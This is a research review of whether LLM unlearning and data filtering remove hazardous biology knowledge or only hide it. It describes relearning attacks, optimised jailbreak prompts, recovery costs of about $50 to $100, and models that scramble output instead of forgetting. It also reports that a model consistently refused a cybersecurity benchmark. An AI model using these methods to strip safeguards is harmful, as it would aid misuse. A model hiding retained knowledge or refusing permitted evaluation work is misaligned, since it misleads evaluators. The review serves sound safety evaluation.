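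Li, Pan and colleagues believed that the method did more than hide the knowledge. When they tested an early form of it, probes reading the network's internal activity could recover almost nothing, and an automated jailbreak still produced only gibberish after more than seven hours. But a model could satisfy the method's formula without losing any knowledge of biology, by learning to recognise dangerous text and scramble whatever follows.

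### Low scores without ignorance

Some unlearned models score well below the 25% expected from guessing, so ignorance alone cannot explain their scores. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that Zephyr scored only 18.5% on WMDP-Bio after LLMU, an unlearning method that runs training in reverse on the data to be forgotten. They counted unanswered questions as wrong. When the model did answer, it was right 68.9% of the time, slightly above the original model's overall score of 66.3%.

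Those figures imply that it answered only about 27% of the questions. It may have answered the easier ones, so the 68.9% doesn't prove that it kept everything. But a model with no knowledge would have done much worse. With RMU, Zephyr scored 14.6% overall and 39.1% on the questions it answered.

Refusal training can also produce a near-chance score. Łucki and colleagues trained another copy of Zephyr to prefer refusals over correct answers on the same subjects. They tested this copy by comparing the probabilities it gave to the answer letters, which is the usual way to keep refusals out of the measurement. It scored 27.9%, lower than the RMU version. This method therefore does not always remove the effect of refusal training, because training a model against the correct answers can also lower their probability in a multiple-choice test.

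### The held-out-facts test

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a sharper test, starting from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, a model that had truly lost the date would have ended up with the same weights, apart from random variation in training. In the language of information theory, the weights after unlearning, U(θ), and the true answer, Y, share no information:

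I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Deeb and Roger use an approximate test of whether unlearning removed facts from a model's weights or only hid them. They make the model unlearn a large set of facts, retrain it on some of them and test it on the rest. They choose unrelated facts, so learning some should not help the model guess the others. If its accuracy on the held-out facts rises, the information must still have been in the weights. The test works because an unlearning method usually hides all the facts in a similar way, so retraining the model on some of them tends to bring back the others.

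Suppose a model knows the opening years of 100 invented bakeries, and a developer applies an unlearning method to all of them. A tester then retrains the model on the years for 80 of the bakeries and asks it four-option multiple-choice questions about the other 20.

| Model | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Original model, after the same retraining | 18 |
| Unlearned model, before retraining | 5 |
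| Unlearned model, after retraining, if it had hidden the years | 17 |
| Unlearned model, after retraining, if it had lost the years | 5 |
| Model that never knew the years, after the same retraining | 5 |

Retraining on 80 bakeries cannot teach the model when the other 20 opened, so a rise from 5 to 17 shows recall. The last row checks the questions. If the model in that row also improved, perhaps because most of the bakeries opened in the same decade, the facts would not be independent and the test would be unreliable.

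Deeb and Roger measure the result by the recovery rate:

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining ÷ original model's accuracy after retraining

In the bakery example, it is 17 ÷ 18, or 94%.

They applied the test to Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which makes the model worse at predicting the forget set and better at the retain set. The facts included dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. In each case they retrained on 628 facts and held out 157. The unlearned models had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the material they were supposed to keep.

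For facts that the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This slightly overstates how much knowledge came back because the formula does not correct for guessing. If the original model scored 65%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 57%, or roughly 80% of the original's accuracy above chance. Most of the knowledge had still survived. Deeb and Roger also tried much stronger RMU on the historical dates. This reduced accuracy on the retained material to 25%, but retraining still recovered the dates.

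Invented birthdays were an exception. Deeb and Roger had to fine-tune the model on these before making it unlearn them, and the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, though still high for RMU. They suspect that fine-tuning adds knowledge superficially, which makes it easier to remove. If so, benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then test unlearning on them may overstate how thoroughly unlearning removes real dangerous knowledge.

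Deeb and Roger checked that their test could detect hidden knowledge by building a model that they knew contained some. They taught birthdays to the first half of the network's layers, then unlearned some of those birthdays by changing only the second half. The model's accuracy on the unlearned birthdays was 35%, and retraining it on some of them raised its accuracy on the rest to 83%.

A model that passes the test might still hold the knowledge. If each fact were hidden in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not expose the others. The test also needs facts that are independent of one another, so it cannot easily measure whether a model has lost a skill such as programming.

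### Recovery from unrelated text

Evaluators can sometimes restore the knowledge without showing the model any of the unlearned facts. Doshi and Stickland fine-tuned their unlearned models on ordinary web text. The score of Zephyr unlearned with RMU rose from 14.6% to 65.7%, close to the original model's 66.3%. The web text may have contained a little biology, but hardly enough to reteach the subject. Doshi and Stickland conclude that the methods probably teach a model a filter that makes it refuse harmful questions, rather than removing the information.

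*BLUR* (2025), an unlearning benchmark, reports a similar pattern for three other methods. Text closely related to the unlearned subject restored more knowledge than unrelated text did, but even lorem ipsum, the scrambled Latin designers use as filler, improved the answers slightly.

Łucki and colleagues compared unlearning directly with refusal training. They gave each version of Zephyr a small amount of further training on harmless material that did not overlap with the unlearned knowledge. NPO, or negative preference optimisation, is an unlearning method that treats the forget set as examples of bad responses. The last column gives each model's accuracy above chance as a share of the original model's.

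| Version of Zephyr | WMDP-Bio score | After harmless training | Share of above-chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | – | – |
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 93% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 70% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 81% |

More of the same training fully restored the knowledge in all three models. RMU was easier to reverse than refusal training, the method it was supposed to improve on. NPO was harder to reverse, but it lowered the MMLU score by six points. Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning methods mainly obscure knowledge, as refusal training does.

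Evidence from inside the network supports this. Researchers commonly think of a layer as storing facts in fixed patterns of weights and calculating how strongly to use each pattern for each input. In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) unlearned well-known concepts in two 7-billion-parameter models, then restored parts of the original models. They scored the result from 0 to 1, where 1 means the outputs match the original model's.

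Restoring the stored patterns gave a recovery score below 0.001, so changes to those patterns alone cannot explain why the models seemed to forget. Restoring the strengths that the original model had calculated in its last few layers gave a score of 0.8 or more. Some of that recovery may be information carried over from the original model, so the near-zero score for the stored patterns is the more convincing result. Hong, Zou and colleagues tested gradient difference but not RMU.

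Knowledge scores and refusal rates can therefore both mislead an evaluator about how much knowledge an unlearned model retains. Its near-chance knowledge score looks like a filtered model's, although retraining may restore most of the knowledge. Its refusal rate depends on how the judge treats gibberish. Phrase matching would find no refusal and count the gibberish as a successful jailbreak, while the StrongREJECT rubric would give it a low score.

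### Do newer methods remove more?

These early experiments covered methods from 2024 or before. Researchers have since designed unlearning methods to survive retraining, and some do much better on the held-out-facts test.

*Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that older unlearning methods mostly change a few "cover layers", which mask knowledge stored elsewhere. Its method, KUnBR, finds the groups of layers that seem to hold most of the unwanted knowledge and puts them into a copy of the original model. That copy has no cover layers, so further unlearning has to change those groups.

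Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer a mathematical explanation. A network's activity varies a lot along a few directions, which they call dominant components, and only slightly along many others, the minor components. They found that unlearning mostly changes the dominant components and that retraining quickly changes them back. In their simplified model of training, the share of the change that retraining reverses along direction k is approximately:

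recovery = 1 − e^(−c·σ²·T)

Here σ² is the variance of the activity along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. Retraining that reverses 95% of the change along a dominant direction would reverse only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Xiao and colleagues therefore concentrate unlearning on the minor components.

The table shows how RMU and the newer methods did on held-out WMDP questions. The last column again corrects for guessing.

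| Study and model | Method | Original score | After unlearning | After retraining | Share of above-chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, Llama | RMU | 65.6% | 29.9% | 64.9% | 98% |
| Guo and colleagues, Llama | KUnBR | 65.6% | 29.2% | 38.8% | 34% |
| Guo and colleagues, Zephyr | RMU | 59.2% | 24.8% | 56.7% | 93% |
| Guo and colleagues, Zephyr | KUnBR | 59.2% | 23.6% | 42.7% | 52% |
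| Xiao and colleagues, Llama | RMU | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 91% |
| Xiao and colleagues, Llama | Best combination | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 20% |

Xiao and colleagues' best combination of techniques left the MMLU score almost unchanged, and retraining restored only about a fifth of the accuracy above chance. Their explanation accounts for only part of that success, because the combination also used CIR, an older technique that removes the dominant components from the weight updates. CIR without the new technique lowered the score after retraining from 55.8% to 37.2%. Adding the new technique to RMU alone lowered it only from 54.6% to 53.9%.

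*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes an unlearning method and reports that retraining on part of the forget set recovered little of the knowledge left out of that retraining. Models unlearned with the method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted retraining better than those unlearned with three older methods, but not as well as a new model trained without the unwanted data. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared existing methods and found that NPO and gradient difference generally withstood retraining on the unlearned subject better than RMU.

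Most of the encouraging results come from the people who designed the methods. RMU also looked robust in its designers' tests, until other researchers adapted their attacks to it. Some of the newer methods may really remove more knowledge, but independent testers would have to try to defeat each one to show how much.

### Can evaluators trust unlearning benchmarks?

*Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024) found that small, harmless changes to benchmark questions could bring back answers that a model had supposedly forgotten. It concluded that the benchmarks are limited measures of progress at best and misleading at worst. Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly support this conclusion.

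In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning methods on TOFU, a popular benchmark of facts about fictional authors. Several methods scored above 0.91 out of 1 on its standard measure of forgetting, but adversarial prompts recovered the facts 72.8% to 84.3% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the original model. The prompts did not change the model's weights, so this kind of failure could also affect closed models.

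Testing each question only once can also hide knowledge, just as allowing one attempt lowers an attack success rate. *Leak@k* (2025) measures the chance that supposedly forgotten knowledge appears when the model gives several responses, and reports that most existing methods fail this test. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) found that models can suppress an answer when a question is asked one way and still give it when the question is asked another way. Every method looked worse under its broader test, both at forgetting and at keeping harmless knowledge.

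*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) traces these problems to evaluations that check only a model's outputs, and recommends examining its internal activity too. That is reasonable, but the early form of RMU passed such a test when probes did not find the knowledge.

Benchmarks can also make unlearning look worse than it is. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) used Phi-1.5, a small model released before the TOFU benchmark of fictional authors existed. They trained it on multiple-choice questions about some of these authors. The model then did significantly better on questions about other authors in the benchmark, although it had no information about them. Patterns in the questions must have helped it, so a gain on such questions would not prove that an unlearned model had recovered hidden knowledge.

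Deeb and Roger had guarded against this problem with their invented birthdays. After the same retraining, a model that had never seen any of them scored at most 31.2% on the held-out birthdays, which is close to chance. They could not run that check on historical dates because Llama 3 already knew those dates. A model trained on filtered data would be a good comparison for real facts.

Feng and colleagues also argue that an optimised prompt can itself supply answers. The strongest prompts that Łucki and colleagues used were 100 tokens long, from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so each could hold roughly 1,500 bits of information. Encoding the answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions would take about 1,430 bits. A prompt could therefore hold that many answers, but this probably does not explain the original result, because Łucki and colleagues optimised the prompt on only six questions,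 which gave it no direct access to the other answers.

A more serious objection is that a recovered multiple-choice score may overstate how much usable help a model can give. With an optimised prompt, the RMU version of Zephyr scored 53.9% when Feng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer letters, but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer. Fine-tuning also restored letter scores better than the probability of the full answer text, particularly after NPO. Similarly, Łucki and colleagues had found that their prompts could make an RMU model talk normally again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. EleutherAI's cloze test gave its filtered models lower scores for the same reason that multiple-choice scores may overstate usable help.

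### Making recovery expensive

Unlearning can be worthwhile even if it leaves some knowledge in the weights. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may not require complete removal, since it might be enough to make the knowledge very hard to reach. They still prefer complete removal as the standard because evaluators have often overestimated how well models resist jailbreaks.

The case for accepting hidden rather than removed knowledge is strongest for closed models, the setting Li, Pan and colleagues intended for their method. As with filtering, the developer can keep a full version for approved users and offer the public the safer one. The public cannot freely retrain the model, so an attacker has to rely mainly on prompts. When Doshi and Stickland tried rewording questions, translating them and adding worked examples, the highest accuracy for Zephyr with RMU on WMDP-Bio was 29.3%, only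 slightly better than guessing. Łucki and colleagues found more effective prompts, but these required access to the weights.

Unlearning makes models less useful to honest users, though. Li, Pan and colleagues found that their method greatly lowered accuracy on ordinary virology questions. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a related problem in which a model answers harmless questions badly because they contain words from the unlearned subject.

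In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tried to make removed capabilities harder to recover in open-weight models by moving a model's behaviour into new weights. They first showed that two models can give almost identical outputs and still differ greatly in how easily someone can restore a capability. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical. When they then trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster.

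A third model, which started from random weights and learned only by imitating the English-only model (a process called distillation), relearned Korean about as slowly as that model did. Lee and colleagues then distilled an unlearned model, which a developer could actually make from an existing model, into a new one with random weights. The new model learned the useful behaviour but not most of the hidden capability.

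Distilling a whole model costs a lot of computing, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights only partly before repairing it by distillation:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

A larger α destroys more of the old weights, so the knowledge is harder to recover but the repair takes more computing. The noise scale, β, mattered less. At the strongest setting, the repaired models resisted retraining as well as models trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and they used 60% to 80% as much computing. The developer also had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Many developers already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, so unlearning first might add little to their costs.

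Those results come from small models trained to forget Korean or arithmetic. On WMDP, the method slowed recovery in Google's Gemma-2-2B but lowered its MMLU score by an average of 4.88 points, and other methods had a similar trade-off between safety and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original pretraining, and a large developer could use far more.

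## What fine-tuning shows about filtered models

Fine-tuning can raise the scores of both filtered and unlearned models, but for different reasons. An unlearned model may still hold the facts, as the held-out-facts test often showed. If a filter removed every trace of them, the model has nothing to recover, so fine-tuning teaches it something new. The result then measures how much training the model needs to learn the facts.

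In the bakery example, a model that never saw the opening years will learn all 100 if someone trains it on them. Data filtering doesn't prevent this. It only means that the attacker has to find the years, put them into a usable form and pay for the training.

Researchers usually measure this cost against an unfiltered twin:

recovery cost = least fine-tuning after which the filtered model does as well as its unfiltered twin

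Researchers can measure, in tokens, computing or money, how much fine-tuning a filtered model needs to catch up with its unfiltered twin. The amount depends partly on the twin, because the filtered model has little to catch up on if its twin knew little. It also depends on the test, since a model may learn to predict the text of biology papers long before it can answer questions about them.

### Ten thousand steps of biology

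EleutherAI tested its filtered models with adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training on the dangerous subject. The training ran for up to 10,000 steps, with one weight update per step, and covered 305 million tokens of scientific papers. In the ten earlier studies EleutherAI used for comparison, the longest attack ran for 3,000 steps. Existing safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

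The choice of papers favoured the attacker, because they came from the WMDP collection, which covers the material that the test questions draw on.

According to EleutherAI's post, all the models improved, but the filtered ones still scored noticeably lower than the unfiltered model. A model protected only by circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of training.

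EleutherAI then repeated the experiment with encyclopedia articles instead of the biology papers. Benign fine-tuning, which uses unrelated material, can teach a model very little about dangerous biology, so a large gain in scores would suggest that the knowledge was already in the weights. The filtered models' scores did not change, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. RMU had earlier failed a similar test with ordinary web text.

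This is probably the best evidence that the knowledge is absent from the filtered models rather than suppressed. It also matters for everyday use because people often fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents and could accidentally remove a weaker safeguard.

EleutherAI also tried to make the dangerous subject harder to learn by mixing false biology into the last part of pretraining. A language model rewrote the papers in two ways, one with subtle errors and the other with changes so heavy that the text was partly nonsense. Models trained on this material learned slightly more slowly from the real papers, as measured by multiple-choice questions. But the false text often raised their scores on other tests. EleutherAI suspects the false text made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit shortcuts in the questions. It found no convincing improvement over filtering alone.

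### Resistance or recovery?

Accounts of how the main experiment ended differ greatly. Stephen Casper, a joint lead author, said in a University of Oxford announcement (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and others, reports that recovering the lost performance takes up to 10,000 steps and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100.

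EleutherAI reported that the filtered models learned from the papers, so they had some basis for acquiring the knowledge. They were still behind the unfiltered model when the attack ended at 10,000 steps, so that figure isn't the number of steps they needed to recover.

EleutherAI calls a model tamper-resistant if it still scores below the unfiltered model after tampering. EleutherAI's filtered models met this definition. The group avoids the stronger word "robust" because it does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data.

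The cost estimate is still useful as the price of one attack. EleutherAI reported about 17 hours of computing on two high-end chips, which Maiwald and colleagues take to cover four fine-tuning runs. That comes to a little under ten chip-hours for each run, or about $50. A rough calculation supports their reading. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so one run needs about:

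6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 12.6 × 10¹⁸ operations

At the speed EleutherAI achieved in pretraining, one chip could do that in six or seven hours.

Fine-tuning that cost $50 recovered part of the missing knowledge, and the cost of recovering all of it is unknown. EleutherAI accepts that this is not much training in absolute terms. Anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the computing power and expertise to run more, and a few thousand extra steps would cost very little.

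EleutherAI expects good training data to be the harder thing to obtain. It notes that WMDP cost over $200,000, and suggests that a suitable collection of documents might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help.

The comparison with WMDP is rough. The $200,000 covered three subjects and included writing and checking test questions, which an attacker would not need. But WMDP covers fairly harmless proxy knowledge, and dangerous material would probably be harder to collect and check for errors. EleutherAI says that how the effort put into such a dataset relates to how well it works is not well understood.

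The need for data also protects less if attackers share their results. One well-equipped group could assemble the documents, fine-tune a model and publish the weights, as people already do with models stripped of their refusals. Everyone else would then only have to download the model to get the knowledge. Filtering therefore seems most useful against people who have little data of their own and cannot get a modified model from someone else.

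Slow recovery is also imperfect evidence of missing knowledge. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found with EleutherAI's own models that recovery speed can reflect how the weights represent a model as well as what it knows. This criticism does not affect the filtered models' lower scores before fine-tuning, which do not depend on recovery speed.

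### Relearning medicine

Rathi and Radford compared how long different kinds of filtering last under fine-tuning. They fine-tuned their models on medical papers until each one predicted new papers as well as the unfiltered model did. They tuned the settings of this attack separately for each model, so that poor settings would not make a safeguard look strong.

At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal with fine-tuning took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, and undoing loss masking took 3 times as many. RMU had made the model worse at predicting medical text, but most of that effect vanished almost immediately.

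Document filtering did much worse, since it took only 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU. This seems to conflict with the results of EleutherAI, which also filtered whole documents but reports that its models resisted over ten times as much fine-tuning as models with post-training safeguards.

The choice of test may explain much of the difference. EleutherAI asked questions about biology, while Rathi and Radford measured how well a model predicts text. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning how they are usually written, without learning much medicine.

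Glarou and Jaggi used the same kind of measure as Rathi and Radford, and their figures suggest that a filtered model can match an unfiltered one on it with very little training. Their largest document-filtered model, with about a billion parameters, matched its unfiltered twin after reading only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about the length of a novel and far too little to teach anyone medicine. The model had learned from educational web pages, so much of its gain probably came from getting used to the style of research papers. Its twin had also learned from web pages but got no such practice before the comparison. The filtered model could therefore predict text as well as its twin while still knowing less medicine.

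An experiment in *Beyond Data Filtering* avoids most of this problem. The researchers trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, then tested how well the models predicted its biology articles. Because the training and test articles both came from Wikipedia, a filtered model had little new style to pick up.

When the filter removed only the biology articles, the model needed 85 million tokens of biology to match its twin. That is around 60% of the roughly 137 million tokens the filter had removed from the Wikipedia text, which is about what one would expect if the model had to learn biology from scratch. A model that had learned biology and then unlearned it with RMU needed only 13 million tokens. Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered model of similar size needed 120,000 tokens of medicine.

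### Subjects in removable parts

The Wikipedia experiment was mainly meant to test Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), an alternative to filtering. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, in this case biology. Text labelled as biology adjusts only the reserved weights, and the developer sets them to zero after training.

SGTM has an advantage over filtering because it tolerates some mistakes in the labels. Once the reserved part of the model has begun to specialise in biology, unlabelled biology text tends to adjust that part too. If a filter misses the same text, the model learns from it normally.

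The SGTM model needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, the same number as a model trained with a stricter filter that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. But SGTM slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5%, and some of its resistance to relearning may come from being a slightly weaker model. When the researchers compared it with a filtered model that they had stopped training early to give it similar general ability, the later parts of the two relearning curves converged.

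*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method called GRAM, which adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. Training text on a subject always adjusts that subject's module and only sometimes adjusts the rest of the network. Switching off a module removes most of what the model knows about its subject.

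GRAM produced results close to those of data filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. To test whether the knowledge was gone, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned the GRAM models on about 500,000 tokens from each removed subject. The models resisted relearning it about as well as filtered models did, and much better than models that had undergone unlearning.

The sample represents an attacker with limited means. Roland and colleagues expect that even filtered models would partly recover with much more data or computing.

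Both methods can produce a full version for trusted users and a restricted version for everyone else from one training run. Filtering needs a separate run for each version, so in an experiment with five versions, GRAM needed a fifth as much training. Before releasing the restricted version openly, a developer would have to delete the sensitive modules, because users could otherwise switch them back on.

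### Models that cannot refuse

A refusal rate has no meaning for some biological models. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to fill in letters that its developer has hidden, much as a chatbot's network learns to predict words. Scientists use its predictions to study how proteins work. The model doesn't converse with users, so it cannot decline a request.

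Developers usually release these models with open weights, and data filtering has been their preferred safeguard. To test how well it works, Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some on a broad collection of proteins and others on the same collection without viral proteins.

Filtering made the models worse at predictions about viral proteins but barely affected most predictions about other proteins. The loss on viral proteins was larger in larger models, because the unfiltered models gained more from their size. In a test that compared predictions with laboratory measurements, a filtered model gained 36% as much from the increase in size as an unfiltered model did on viral proteins, and 99% as much on other proteins.

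The loss was also cheap to reverse. Further training on the removed proteins restored nearly all the lost performance in models of every size. For the largest model, this took between 14 × 10¹⁸ and 24 × 10¹⁸ operations, or $47 to $79 of computing. The range is wide because Maiwald and colleagues tested that model at only a few points during training. Recovering the viral predictions also made a medium-sized model slightly worse at predictions about other proteins.

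EleutherAI's headline result may not contradict this one, because the two attacks used similar amounts of computing. EleutherAI's language model was still behind after about 12.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, slightly less than the protein model needed to recover. The language model might have caught up with a longer run, or it might already have learned most of what it could from those papers.

The bigger difference is in how easily attackers can get the data. The cost estimate for protein models excludes finding and preparing the removed material. Maiwald and colleagues consider this reasonable because most of the relevant data is already public. EleutherAI's hope that the need for data will hold attackers back is therefore much less justified for these models.

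Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the most sensitive data or to the models themselves. Controlling data access could work if a model cannot learn the missing material from related proteins, and their results on this are encouraging. Removing data about one group of viruses mostly affected predictions about that group, which suggests that the models had relied on that data and could not easily replace it with data about other groups.

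The study has several limits. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and all the models share one design. They tested only one kind of attack, and others may take fewer resources. Their tests measure how well a model predicts the properties of proteins, which may be a poor guide to how much it could help someone cause harm.

Scale AI worked with university researchers and other organisations to develop BioRiskEval, a framework for testing biological models. Using it, they found that harmful knowledge may persist in a filtered model's hidden layers, the parts of the network between its input and output, and that common techniques can recover it. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson discuss what this means for open-weight models such as Evo 2, which was trained on genomes.

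If a filter removed all the dangerous data, any dangerous knowledge the model still has must come from the data the filter kept. That would be the biological version of the worry that a chatbot could reconstruct dangerous facts from ordinary science. It is somewhat at odds with Maiwald and colleagues' finding that their models did not readily generalise from one group of viruses to another, though the two projects used different models and tests.

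Evaluators of a finished model such as Evo 2 also lack an unfiltered version to compare it with. Maiwald and colleagues raise this problem about an earlier study, in which fine-tuning on the removed data improved some of Evo 2's abilities. Without an unfiltered version, nobody can tell how much ability the filter removed or what share of it the fine-tuning restored.

### Does recovery cost more in larger models?

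The table compares four experiments, giving the amount of fine-tuning that a filtered model needed to match its unfiltered twin.

| Material removed | Model size (parameters) | Test | Tokens needed | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical web pages | 1 billion | Predicting medical papers | 100,000 | 0.0005% |
| Wikipedia biology articles | 254 million | Predicting biology articles | 85 million | 2.3% |
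| Documents on dangerous biology | 6.9 billion | WMDP-Bio questions | More than 305 million | More than 0.05% |
| Viral proteins | 3 billion | Filling in hidden parts of proteins | Up to 1.4 billion | Up to 0.4% |

The amount of fine-tuning needed to restore filtered knowledge varies so much that a claim such as "filtering resists fine-tuning" means little unless the test and the amount of training are given. The experiments also differ too much to work out the effect of model size by comparing the rows. Researchers would need to train models of several sizes in the same way to measure it.

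Glarou and Jaggi did so for medicine. The next table shows how many tokens of medical papers their models needed. The last column is for DETER, their combination of document filtering and active suppression.

| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 1,580,000 |
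| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 230,000 | 2,090,000 |

DETER's advantage over document filtering grew from threefold to twentyfold. Applying RMU to a document-filtered model after pretraining increased the fine-tuning needed for the attack by only a third to a half, and this changed little as the models grew. But these figures are again based on text prediction. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their two largest models and tested them on medical questions, DETER did no better than token filtering. They also changed some settings for the largest models, which makes the last row less comparable with the others.

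The protein and language results seem to conflict on the effect of model size. Rathi and Radford found that the fine-tuning needed, as a share of pretraining, fell as models got larger, while Maiwald and colleagues found that it rose.

Part of the disagreement comes from how each group trained its models. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, so the same amount of fine-tuning was a smaller share of the total. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining text.

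Glarou and Jaggi also gave larger models more text, and the same results for their token-filtered models look very different depending on the unit used. From the smallest model to the largest, the number of tokens needed rose by about 40%, while the computing needed rose about 13-fold because each token takes more computing to process in a larger model. As a share of pretraining, the amount needed fell to about a sixth of its value for the smallest model.

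The protein result is also less clear at the largest sizes. Between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the computing needed to recover the ability to fill in hidden letters rose by a factor of three to six. Each token took about four times as much computing in the larger model, so the number of tokens needed may not have grown. The evidence for growth is stronger among the smaller models.

The choice of unit cannot explain everything, though. As the models grew, the number of tokens needed fell slightly in document-filtered language models but rose over most of the size range in protein models.

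Maiwald and colleagues describe two opposing effects of model size. Larger models learn faster from each step of fine-tuning, but filtering also leaves them further behind their unfiltered twins. The second effect was stronger in their protein models. The first may be stronger in document-filtered language models, because document filtering leaves many medical words in the training text and so creates a smaller gap. This would also explain why the number of fine-tuning tokens rose with model size under token filtering, which creates a much larger gap. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

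Researchers also have yet to measure recovery with factual questions across a range of model sizes. EleutherAI used such questions but attacked models of only one size, while the language-model studies that covered several sizes measured recovery by how well the models predicted text. It is therefore unclear whether larger filtered language models need more or less training to learn dangerous facts.

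## How released models are assessed

Researchers who study filtering can train an unfiltered version of the same model and attack both for as long as they like. People who assess commercial models usually have only the versions the developer gives them, sometimes for only a few weeks before release. The best recent assessments measure what a model can do separately from what it is willing to do. Others include a compliance score but no matching test of knowledge, which would make a filtered model look dangerous.

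### One model under several safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its flagship closed model, on 17 November 2026, three weeks after giving access to SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology. To prevent biological misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and separate classifiers block those it might still answer. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards switched on.

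In one test, the model is asked to get around the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. The table shows how often each version refused.

| Version | Model's own refusals | Classifiers | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early test version | On | Off | 2.1% |
| Updated test version | On | Off | 100% |
| Three versions with production safeguards | On | On | 100% |
| "Railfree" version, never released | Off | Off | 0% |

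SecureBio considered the 2.1% its most important finding, because test versions of earlier OpenAI models had refused every request on this task without help from classifiers. It reported its preliminary results four days after getting access, and OpenAI then supplied the updated version. SecureBio would have missed the problem if it had tested only the production versions, because their classifiers blocked everything. But a jailbreak might get past the classifiers, or OpenAI might switch them off for a trusted customer, which would leave the model's own refusals as the only protection.

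Knowledge hardly differed between versions of GPT-6.2 Astra. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology laboratories, four versions scored between about 59% and 62%, compared with 21.6% for human experts. The railfree version scored 69.8% on the screening task that the production versions always refused. The model's safety therefore comes from its safeguards, not from missing knowledge. A refusal rate alone would not have shown this, though testing refusals was still necessary because a knowledge score would not have revealed the weakness that OpenAI fixed.

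The virology scores leave out any questions the model refused:

refusal-corrected accuracy = correct answers ÷ (questions − refusals)

Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 36 of the other 60 right. Its corrected accuracy, which leaves out the refusals, is 60%. This is an estimate of what the model can do, but a user who asks all 100 questions gets only 36 correct answers. SecureBio likewise notes that its corrected scores do not measure how much help users can get with production safeguards in place.

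The correction assumes that the refused questions are about as hard as the others. If a model refuses mainly the most specialised questions, its corrected score will be too high. If it refuses nearly everything, few answers are left to score. In an earlier assessment of another model, SecureBio found that frequent refusals limited what it could learn from a protein-design test. SaferAI, another non-profit, could not finish a cybersecurity benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model consistently refused, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

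A version without safeguards avoids this difficulty, but for a closed model, only the developer can provide one. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of both versions of that earlier OpenAI model. The version without safeguards set a new record on a DNA-screening task, while the version OpenAI planned to launch refused the task.

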